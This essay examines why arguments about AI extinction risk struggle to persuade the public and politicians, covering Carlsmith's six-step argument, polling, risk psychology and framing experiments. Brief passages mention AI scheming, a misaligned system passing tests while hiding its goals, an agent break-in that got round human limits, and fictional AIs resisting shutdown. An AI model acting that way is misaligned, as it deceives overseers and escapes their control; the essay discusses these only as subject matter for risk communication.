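If each listener has an 80% chance of accepting each of the six steps, independently of the others, about 26% of listeners (0.8⁶) would accept all six. With a 90% chance per step, about 53% would.

| Chance of accepting each step | Share left after 3 steps | After 6 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
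| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

Retelling makes the losses worse. If 80% of the remaining listeners get through each of six steps, 262 out of 1,000 reach the conclusion. If each of them explains the argument equally well to one friend, about 69 friends reach it, and if those friends do the same, about 18 of their friends do. Real retellings are probably less accurate than the original. García Martínez, ControlAI's adviser, warns that a dense argument may persuade people in the room who then forget it, and that politicians are reluctant to speak about something they cannot put in their own words.

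But people's beliefs about the steps are not independent. Suppose half the listeners accept everything, perhaps because they trust the speaker, while the other half accept each step with a probability of 0.6. The average for each step is still 80%, but now about 52% reach the conclusion (all of the first half and about 5% of the second). The correlation between any two steps is only 0.25, which was Field's threshold for treating two of AI researchers' beliefs as linked. So even loosely connected beliefs can double the share who reach the conclusion. If the same 20% of listeners rejected every step and the rest accepted them all, 80% would reach it.

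Accepting one step can also make a person less likely to accept another. Someone who is very impressed by AI may expect it to become extremely capable, and therefore doubt that it would end up with the wrong goal. Someone unimpressed may expect it to get goals wrong all the time but never to be capable enough for this to matter. If a different 20% of the audience rejected each step, then after five steps everybody would have rejected one. So if 80% of people accept each step, anywhere from 0% to 80% could accept the whole argument. Pollsters do not seem to have asked the same people about all six steps, so nobody knows where in this range the public falls.

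### The same arithmetic as a reason for doubt

The multiplication also applies to one person's confidence. Someone who is 80% sure of each step should still think the conclusion is probably false, so a listener who agrees with every step but doubts the conclusion may be reasoning well.

Carlsmith reached his original estimate of about 5% in this way. His probabilities for the six premises were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, so he considered four of them more likely than not.

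Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, criticises this style of estimate. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky sees three common faults:

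- People don't fully imagine how different the world must be if the earlier stages have already happened, so they rate the later ones too low.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

One surprising nomination is weak evidence, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. A commenter on the essay quoted a participant in a large forecasting project, who recalled that its best forecasters multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time. Multiplying is valid when every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier stages. Each estimate therefore has to be checked for these faults individually.

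Carlsmith had thought about all of them. He calls his figure a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. He also rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six and got about 5% again, but this is a weak check because, as he admits, he was by then used to thinking in terms of six. When he gave the premises low or high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Some of his other doubts suggest that his figure may be too high. The whole story strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and the people he talks to most about the subject are mostly worried about it.

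Even the lower estimates do not justify ignoring the argument. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess catastrophic risks in public debate, criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing such concerns as fearmongering, and argues that the bar for taking them seriously should be low. That seems like ordinary prudence to me. A doctor who puts the chance of meningitis at 5% still orders the test, even though the patient probably doesn't have it.

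### Where parliamentarians got stuck

In ControlAI's briefings, listeners got stuck at several points in the argument. One parliamentarian responded that if a company's AI system posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it. That is what boards are for!" Someone who believes this won't accept the fifth step, that people fail to notice or correct the problem in time. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and says most people quickly see that they don't.

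That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a board that misses ordinary problems might still stop a project that could kill its own members. Carlsmith offers better reasons to doubt that a board would stop it. A board can act only on what it knows, and a misaligned system may behave well in every test. The company may fear losing to a rival, and most of the harm would fall on outsiders. As more companies become able to build such systems, one careless board may be enough to let a dangerous project go ahead. If ten boards each had an independent 95% chance of stopping such a project, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 60%, so multiplying the probabilities here weakens the reassuring view.

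The parliamentarian did have some grounds for this view. Carlsmith points out that drug companies compete hard without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market pressure. Trust in boards is a crude version of the case for human control that Narayanan and Kapoor make at length.

People who believe that a scheming system must be conscious or evil get stuck at the third step, in which training produces a goal nobody intended. García Martínez answers that a system can simply work out that its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own long-term goals. But this answer assumes that a machine can have goals of its own, which these people have not yet accepted. They need an example of training producing such a goal, like the agent that learned to go to the coin's old location. The same misconception can also lead people to accept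 the argument's conclusion for a bad reason, because they expect machines to wake up and turn evil.

The staffer who thought ChatGPT was good only for mediocre chicken recipes had not accepted the argument's first step, that developers will build very capable AI. García Martínez calls this view relatively common and quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who sympathises with people whose experience of AI is junk on Facebook or a clumsy customer service bot and who wonder how it could take over the world. Using better products can change people's minds without anyone explaining this step to them. The remark dates from May 2025 or earlier, and AI products have improved since then, so fewer people probably doubt the first step now.

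### Reaching the conclusion without the steps

About three in four Americans tell pollsters they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, which we would not expect if the argument's length were the main obstacle. The limited evidence on understanding does fit that explanation, since it suggests that few people understand the risk. The 27% of voters who thought extinction likely is very close to the 26% in the worked example, but this is a coincidence, because the 80% behind the example is invented and the pollsters did not take anyone through the argument.

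Many people evidently become interested in the risk without first following the whole argument. García Martínez found that opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the question "How so?", which a little-known policy adviser is badly placed to answer. Showing parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and letting them read which scientists and company heads had signed it, worked better. "Oh, there's even Bill Gates," some remarked. The explanation of how AI works came afterwards, once they had a reason to listen.

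Relying on experts replaces the argument's six steps with a single belief, that the experts know what they are talking about. Most people come to believe in viruses this way, and it is reasonable when they cannot check the evidence themselves. It works less well when experts disagree, as they do about alignment risk. An MP who knows only which experts are worried has little to say to a constituent who cites eminent sceptics, and no good way to judge whether a proposed law would reduce the danger.

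The argument's length also does not easily explain why awareness has changed. Far more Americans named AI unprompted in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys in 2026 than in 2022, though the argument was no shorter. One plausible reply is that the argument is now effectively shorter for people who use capable AI every day, because they no longer need persuading of its first step, but the surveys did not test this.

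### Incomprehension or disagreement?

Inferential distance can become an excuse. An advocate who fails to convince a sceptic can always say that the sceptic is missing a step, without considering that the argument might be wrong. Yudkowsky's essay makes this easy because its main example is evolution, where the explainer is right. Astrologers are also many steps away from the public, so inferential distance does not show that an argument is correct.

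To its credit, the essay makes the explainer responsible for starting from what the audience already accepts. Its claim can also be tested, because if a missing step is the problem, supplying it should reduce the disagreement. García Martínez's experience with the belief about boards suggests that it sometimes does. But many of the AI researchers Gates interviewed still rejected the argument after hearing it explained.

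*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) reports a more demanding test. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics exchange arguments and evidence. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The exchange did little to close the gap. The institute had picked people who disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most, but not knowing the other side's arguments cannot be the main reason they still disagreed.

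Part of the dispute was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with the economist Ezra Karger about the institute's work, reports that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. They could accept much of the argument and still think it unlikely to matter this century.

An advocate can find out whether a sceptic has missed a step in the argument or rejects a premise by asking them to restate it and say which premise fails. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, similarly sorts the claims of "doomer" and "boomer" guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A sceptic who can name the faulty premise needs evidence about that premise, and another introduction to AI will only annoy them. The advocate may also be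 missing steps in the sceptic's reasoning. Someone who has never tried to introduce new software in a hospital may not see why Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly.

### Do real incidents shorten the path?

A real incident can replace a theoretical step in the argument. After the Hugging Face break-in, nobody had to argue from first principles that AI can act as an agent or get round the limits people set for it. In 2025, García Martínez was already using laboratory examples of scheming, including a video of under two minutes. García Martínez found that concrete cases of worrying behaviour help to bridge the gap, "even if only partially".

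The latest rise in unprompted awareness fits the idea that incidents raise awareness, but the heads of AI companies were issuing warnings in the same months. Briefed parliamentarians had also become more willing to sign ControlAI's statement before the Hugging Face incident.

Incidents also provide no evidence for some steps of the argument. The break-in did not show that an agent would seek power on a large scale, or that people would be unable to stop it. Someone unfamiliar with the argument may see the break-in as hacking, and so as misuse. Carlsmith expects early failures of this kind and compares them to children's lies, which adults easily spot, though spotting them is little evidence of whether anyone could catch a much cleverer liar.

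A failure that people contain may even make the conclusion harder to accept. Suppose 80% of listeners accept each of the six steps, independently of the others, so that 26% accept all six. If an incident raises acceptance of two steps to 95%, the share who accept all six rises to 37%. But if the incident ends with engineers switching the system off, and acceptance of the step in which people fail to correct the problem falls to 60%, the share drops back to 28%.

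## Why do people who believe in the risk rarely make it a priority?

More than nine in ten American voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not rank AI among their top two political issues. Psychologists have described several biases that could explain this gap, but they studied them in other contexts, and in the most similar experiments, correcting people's reasoning did not change their priorities. Two simpler explanations are at least as plausible. People may hold their views about extinction loosely, and they may see little they can do.

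### Belief without priority

The gap between believing in the risk and making it a priority is clearest in a poll of registered voters that Jain reported for The Argument, an American magazine. 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely and didn't list AI.

By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI as a leading issue, which is roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4% who listed AI came from the remaining 73% of voters, or about one in 18. People who expected AI to end humanity were therefore barely more likely than anyone else to treat it as a leading issue, and rounding could account for part of that difference. Most of the voters who prioritised AI must have had some other worry about it.

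The poll's headline also says that the 25% "don't care", which is an overstatement, since voters limited to two choices may still care a lot about a third issue. But other polls also put AI close to the bottom. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in contested districts which one issue Congress should put first. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked for the two biggest issues facing the country, and 46% named the cost of living as one of them.

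| When (2026) | Question | Chose AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Top priority for Congress | 1% | Navigator Research |
| May–June | Two top issues | 6% | Jain |
| June | Biggest issue | 1% | Echelon Insights |
| June | Biggest or second biggest issue | 4% | Echelon Insights |

All of these polls came before the summer's incidents with AI agents, but the November midterms brought no obvious change. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, who said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". Mills gives neither the sample size nor the wording, so the exact figure deserves little trust, but a low figure fits PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), in which about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten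 chose the state of democracy. Votes also depend on the candidates, since a voter who ranks AI first cannot act on it if both candidates hold the same position.

On the same day, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found large majorities against building data centres in voters' own communities. The objections Mills describes concern electricity bills, water and surveillance, so the results are almost no evidence of what voters think about alignment risk. But they do show that people will act on AI when it is near where they live and they can vote on it.

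### The size of the harm

People's concern often fails to grow with the number of victims, a pattern that psychologists call scope insensitivity. In the best-known demonstration, researchers asked shoppers what they would pay to protect migrating birds by covering ponds of waste oil. One group heard that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, differences small enough that chance could explain them, and the median was $25 in all three groups.

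Desvousges, Gable and colleagues (1993), in *Contingent valuation*, point out that even 200,000 birds were less than 2% of the population. Shoppers who thought of each number as "a small share of the birds" had some reason to give the same answer. The researchers concluded that people struggle to put meaningful values on such small changes, which is as much a criticism of surveys as a finding about how people think. Emotion may matter too. *Frozen by stress* recounts an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich in which people who saw pandas presented in an emotive way offered similar sums to save one panda or four.

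If concern about AI works like this, eight billion deaths may weigh on a voter little more than a million would. The closest test covers human extinction in general, with advanced AI as one of several examples. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a danger to a city of one million people. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5% in that half and 20% in the other, so the comparison did make people more sensitive to the stakes.

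The participants then rated, on a scale from −3 to +3, whether limited resources should go to extinction risks or to everyday issues such as health care. The two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64, a difference that chance could easily explain. Scope insensitivity evidently affects the threshold people state, but their priorities did not measurably change when it weakened.

### Underestimating growth

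In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponentially growing series by intuition. According to Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, most people took account of only about a fifth of the growth rate when they saw numbers, and about a twenty-fifth when they saw graphs.

They illustrate the difficulty with an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If the growth continues, the index reaches 22,026 in 1980. Someone who assumes a fifth of the actual growth rate multiplies by about 1.2 each year instead of 2.7, and so expects about 400 (148 × e^(0.2 × 5)).

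Later studies found the same error with epidemics. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, the median guess for a disease growing by 26% a day was 15,000, when the right answer was about 999,000. People told instead that it doubled every three days gave a median guess of 256,000. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) showed in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* that correcting people's mistake also increased their support for social distancing.

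None of these experiments involved AI. Poor intuition about growth could well lead people to expect next year's AI systems to resemble this year's. That would help explain why people doubt the danger, but these voters already think extinction is likely. For them, the error could matter only by making the danger seem further off than it is.

### Recall and distance

People often judge how likely or how large something is by what comes easily to mind, a habit Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. In one of their 1973 demonstrations, some people estimated 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to 8, while others estimated the same product written from 8 down to 1. The answer is 40,320, and people who started from 8 came much closer. The first four numbers multiply to 1,680 in the descending version, compared with 24 in the ascending one.

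*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites the argument that people neglect new dangers and very rare catastrophes because they judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, and these have no memorable ones. The argument can be extended to AI by analogy, since no AI system has ever killed a billion people, but no experiment backs that extension, and it fits poorly with the past year's evidence. The Existential Risk Observatory's open question shows that AI now comes to mind much more readily as a cause of extinction, yet by Buchanan's account it still came last among voters' concerns in November.

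Psychological distance is the sense that something is far away in time or place, or that it happens to other people. The idea is prominent in research on inaction over climate change, but the evidence that it applies to AI is indirect. Jain and a colleague argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters feel it in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. That fits the theory, although people may simply know more about jobs that AI has already changed.

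People may also give the risk low priority because they believe it is far off. Schubert and colleagues mention two older surveys in which most of the people who expected humanity to die out thought this was at least 500 years away. A voter who expects AI to cause human extinction in 2600 can reasonably worry more about this month's rent.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the last two was greater than the difference between the first two, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end all future generations. He expected most people to disagree.

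Schubert and colleagues tested this using the deaths of 80% and 100% of the population, and most people answered as Parfit had predicted. They also tried versions meant to draw attention away from the immediate deaths or towards the future. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order thought the second step was worse.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
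| Plain | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

In the American sample, the difference between the sterility version and the plain version could have been due to chance. The pattern otherwise held in both countries, which suggests that people picture the dying and don't think about the centuries afterwards unless prompted. Among people who already considered extinction risk the most important cause, 86% picked the second step in the plain version, but that comparison included only 28 of them, recruited through channels where Parfit's argument is familiar.

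These experiments did not test views of AI, since they gave no cause for the catastrophe. Failing to see extinction as uniquely bad could explain why someone ranks it level with a war that would kill billions, but it hardly explains why they rank it below homelessness. Even for a voter who cares only about people alive today, a 5% chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, more than enough to compete with health care as a priority.

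### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

When voters say that extinction is likely, there is good reason to doubt that they believe it in the way they believe that prices are high, although most of these explanations assume they do.

When Coleman and colleagues surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But the median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would need to be 30% to justify that priority. For 71% of participants, the required chance was higher than their own estimate. So at least a third of the sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the highest priority, even though they put the risk below the level they said would justify it.

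The format of the question also has a large effect. In March 2024, 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But many people must have ranked it near the top or bottom, because the standard deviation of its rank was 2.7, and it would have been 2.3 if its rankings had been spread evenly across the eight places.

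The oddest discrepancy is between two of the team's experiments, from January and March 2023. Both asked people to choose between extinction risk and the same everyday issues, apparently on the same scale. Without any intervention, the January group leaned towards extinction risk (+0.54) and the March group leaned against it (−0.68). The difference is more than ten standard errors, which is too large to be chance. Some detail of the questionnaire probably affected people's answers far more than either experiment's intervention did.

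Surveys on other subjects show how easily people agree with an extreme suggestion. In one experiment that Desvousges and colleagues describe, 34% of respondents said yes when asked whether they would pay $1,000 for environmental protection. When the researchers instead asked people to name their own maximum, only 4% gave a figure above $1,000. People commit to even less when they agree that AI will "likely" end humanity.

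By this account, there is little gap between belief and priorities to explain, because many of the 27% never believed in the risk firmly enough for it to shape their priorities. That would also explain why they ranked AI much as other voters did. But a loosely held belief is still a belief, and this explanation cannot cover everyone. Some people presumably do expect a catastrophe and still give priority to everyday concerns such as groceries.

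### What can a voter do about it?

It makes sense for people with limited time to ignore dangers they cannot affect. Coleman and colleagues asked how far different actors could reduce extinction risk if they wanted to, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8 on average, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. In their first survey, 92% of respondents thought humanity could lower the risk at least slightly. So most people think the risk can be reduced, but they see that as somebody else's job. Even members of parliament briefed by ControlAI wanted to know what they could do.

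This better explains why few people write letters or join campaigns than how they rank issues. No individual voter can bring down the price of food either, yet voters rank the cost of living first in polls. And when pollsters ask about national priorities, they are in effect asking what the government should work on, and people think the power to prevent extinction lies with the government.

Voters might still doubt that politicians have a workable plan. High prices also hurt people whether or not anyone can lower them, while people notice the risk from AI only if they choose to think about it. The data-centre votes fit this explanation because the ballot gave people a direct say, but they fit psychological distance equally well because the buildings were going up nearby.

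### Why psychology alone does not predict neglect

Given other findings from psychology, we would expect people to fear AI too much. Research on how people perceive risk, much of it by the psychologist Paul Slovic, has found that dangers seem greater when they are new, dreadful and outside people's control, and AI is all three. People can also fear a danger more when an example is easy to recall, and *The Terminator* provides a vivid fictional one. Someone who is insensitive to numbers may also treat a 1% risk much like a 20% one.

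The same set of biases can explain either panic about AI or neglect of it, so we can't use them to predict either one until someone measures how strong each bias is. If polls had shown Americans putting AI above the economy, commentators could have explained that just as easily by citing dread, novelty and films.

One result suggests that people overstate the danger when they answer without reflection. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. Most of those trained got at least two of three practice problems right. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% with the training and 12% without it. The training did not change participants' priorities, although advocates might expect it to raise the priority of extinction because the stakes are so large.

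Voters also rank climate change low, though it is another long-term danger. In the poll by Echelon Insights, 6% put the environment and climate change first or second, hardly more than the 4% for AI, even though climate change has had decades of news coverage and most people can name it as a threat unprompted. The reasons voters rank AI low therefore probably have little to do with AI itself. Fixed habits of mind also cannot explain why unprompted awareness of AI risk rose so steeply after 2022, because those habits did not change.

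### Telling bias from a reasoned low priority

If a bias is responsible, correcting it should change people's priorities, just as correcting their error about growth changed their support for social distancing. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by showing one group how quickly capabilities have grown, then asking that group and a control group to rank issues. The experiments by Coleman and colleagues count against two versions of the bias explanation, insensitivity to scale and ignorance of expected value, but they were not specific to AI and measured opinions within minutes of the intervention.

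People who neglect the risk because they think they can't affect it should respond to different information than people who neglect it because it feels distant. A voter who ignores AI because they think nothing can be done should rank it higher after learning of a measure that would work and that their vote could help to pass. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary distance and influence independently, for example by describing a harm as either local or remote, and as either open to a public vote or not. Campaigners have tested which messages mobilise people, but a message could succeed for either reason.

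A pollster could test whether answers are shallow by asking the same people again a month later, and by asking when they expect the catastrophe and how it would happen. If people who say "likely" both times and give a date within their children's lifetimes still leave AI off their list of priorities, weak belief can't explain why.

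## Do the words used to describe the risk matter?

The subject of a message about AI risk affects how people respond, but the term used for the risk seems to matter much less. In one large American test, messages about jobs and children made people more likely to say they would act than messages about extinction did. Experiments that swapped one term for another hardly changed anyone's opinion. Neither kind of study measured whether people understood alignment risk afterwards.

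Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue to emphasize and which words to use. A campaigner who wants companies to test AI systems before releasing them could talk about a chatbot that harmed a teenager, or about a system that nobody can switch off. The request is the same in both cases, but the audience learns different things about AI.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked how to build public pressure for AI regulation. They take the risk of extinction seriously and say early warnings about it moved them to act. But they suspected that such warnings do not work on most of the public, partly because people avoid reminders of death and engage less with dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these effects for AI.

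A survey in October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

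Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and people more often picked messages on the other three themes as the least persuasive. Existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract says it came last in every demographic group, but the results section says it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

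Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18), so chance probably had little effect on the overall order. The small number of messages is a bigger problem. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down its theme's average. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Three different messages about extinction might also have scored differently from the three tested.

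The scores are also relative, so a theme could come last even if it would persuade half the country to sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues rank the themes in their text without saying how far apart they were, and the method cannot show how many people would act on any of them. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so there is reason to doubt that the top theme would produce as many signatures as its score suggests.

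Being willing to act on a risk is also different from being aware of it. Someone who understands how an AI system could acquire an unintended goal might still choose the message about jobs, because unemployment feels closer. According to the paper, around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same as the 57% who worried about jobs in a five-country survey it draws on. People apparently did not reject the extinction messages simply because they had never considered the danger.

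The paper also argues that three years of prominent warnings failed to mobilise the public, citing the low number of Google searches for "AI extinction". The warnings may have informed people without moving them to act. Over the same three years, the share of Americans who named AI unprompted as an extinction risk rose from 7% to 24% in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

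Some AI ethics scholars object to extinction warnings because they think the warnings draw attention away from bias, the treatment of workers and surveillance. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023, calling for a focus on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". They and other critics also think talk of extinction suits technology companies. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that people worried about extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

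Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens to individual readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

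If extinction talk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about extinction should worry less about these harms than the control group does. The table shows how much higher or lower their ratings were than the control group's.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
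| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI could cause existential harm. In most comparisons they also slightly raised concern about immediate harms, but only the increase of 0.18 in the first experiment remained clearly significant after correction for the many hypotheses tested.

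One result does favour the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, and the result was borderline significant after the correction. The third experiment did not replicate this. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, roughly one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. A small effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

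People in all groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the question asked them to suppose that the harm had happened. This resembles the insensitivity to scale that psychologists have found elsewhere, though many people may have given both a score near the top.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomes the finding and argues that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry more about others too. It also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so she is very unlikely to have set out to defend extinction warnings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

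The critics can reasonably reply that their claim also concerns institutions. A reader can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a research funder has a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, cites the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

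*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords shared this concern. The Lords warned that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, though they accepted that a catastrophe could not be ruled out. The article adds that wealthy countries' focus on extinction can hide harms in poorer countries, where disinformation had done damage even before chatbots. Testing whether extinction warnings draw institutions' attention away from present harms would require comparing budgets, hearings and new rules before and after those warnings became prominent in 2023. Even that comparison might not settle the question, because total attention to AI has grown so much that present harms could have received more attention than before but a smaller share of the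 total.

### "AI safety", "alignment" and "superintelligence"

The field's vocabulary is awkward for outsiders. "AI safety" can mean stopping a chatbot from producing insults, preventing a self-driving car from crashing, or preventing human extinction, so two politicians who both promise to support it can mean different things by it. "Alignment" suggests car wheels, and even among the AI researchers Field surveyed, a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The meaning of "superintelligence" is easier to guess, but the word sounds like science fiction.

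"Loss of control", a seemingly plain alternative, is also ambiguous. A volunteer who canvassed for a New York congressional candidate in 2026 reports in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that voters readily discussed the idea that "we could lose control over it". A commenter objected that people take this to mean that companies, governments and employers use AI in ways that ordinary people cannot influence. The focus groups run for Trippenbach and colleagues give this some support. Participants in one group of tech-minded city dwellers talked about AI as part of a wider loss of control, and one complained that rich people "just see dollar signs". A voter could therefore agree with the canvasser while thinking about billionaires rather than the AI itself.

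No published experiment seems to compare these terms directly, but several compare similar choices of words. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked Americans for their views on AI before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles about it. Some people read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The study covered both language models and the systems that recommend products and videos.

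Across 718 readers, the human-like wording made no clear difference to any of 13 measures, including fear of losing control of AI, and on 12 of them the data favoured no effect. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they worried more about losing control was inconclusive. The articles may have made people feel worse about AI in general without teaching them much about this danger. However, the questions on control also changed between the two surveys, which makes a shift harder to detect.

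More than a decade ago, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested a much more lurid label, "killer robots", after critics accused the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots of using its name to frighten people. She surveyed 1,000 Americans, asking half about "killer robots" and half about "autonomous weapons". She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that most opposed the weapons under either name, and that the difference was within the margin of error. With 500 people in each half, the survey could have missed a difference of five or six points, but it rules out that the label created most of the opposition. Carpenter said campaigners had told her that the name was always meant more to get the media's attention, which it did.

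Changing the argument has more effect. Bingaman, Brewer and Paintsil (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than after reading about it as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. These studies suggest that advocates' choice between "alignment" and "control" probably matters little, at least in a single message. Years of repeated exposure could have effects that none of these experiments would detect.

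Explaining a term may also help more than replacing it. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several definitions of AI. The two best made people more likely to understand that AI detects patterns in data and less likely to focus on it as sentient or conscious. These definitions remove one common misunderstanding of alignment risk, but they don't explain how a system that detects patterns could end up pursuing a goal, and a listener might even conclude that it can't.

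### What does *The Terminator* teach?

Many advocates dislike comparisons between AI risk and *The Terminator*, in which a military computer system called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" have damaged work on AI risk, because people reasonably find the idea ridiculous. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that critics attack film plots instead of the scientific hypotheses, which concern an AI that is indifferent to people rather than one that hates them.

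A writer called skluug replies that these critics have misremembered the film. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet fights back because its operators panic and "try to pull the plug", not because it hates anyone. That is close to instrumental convergence, since a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is an even better example, because it attacks the crew after they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

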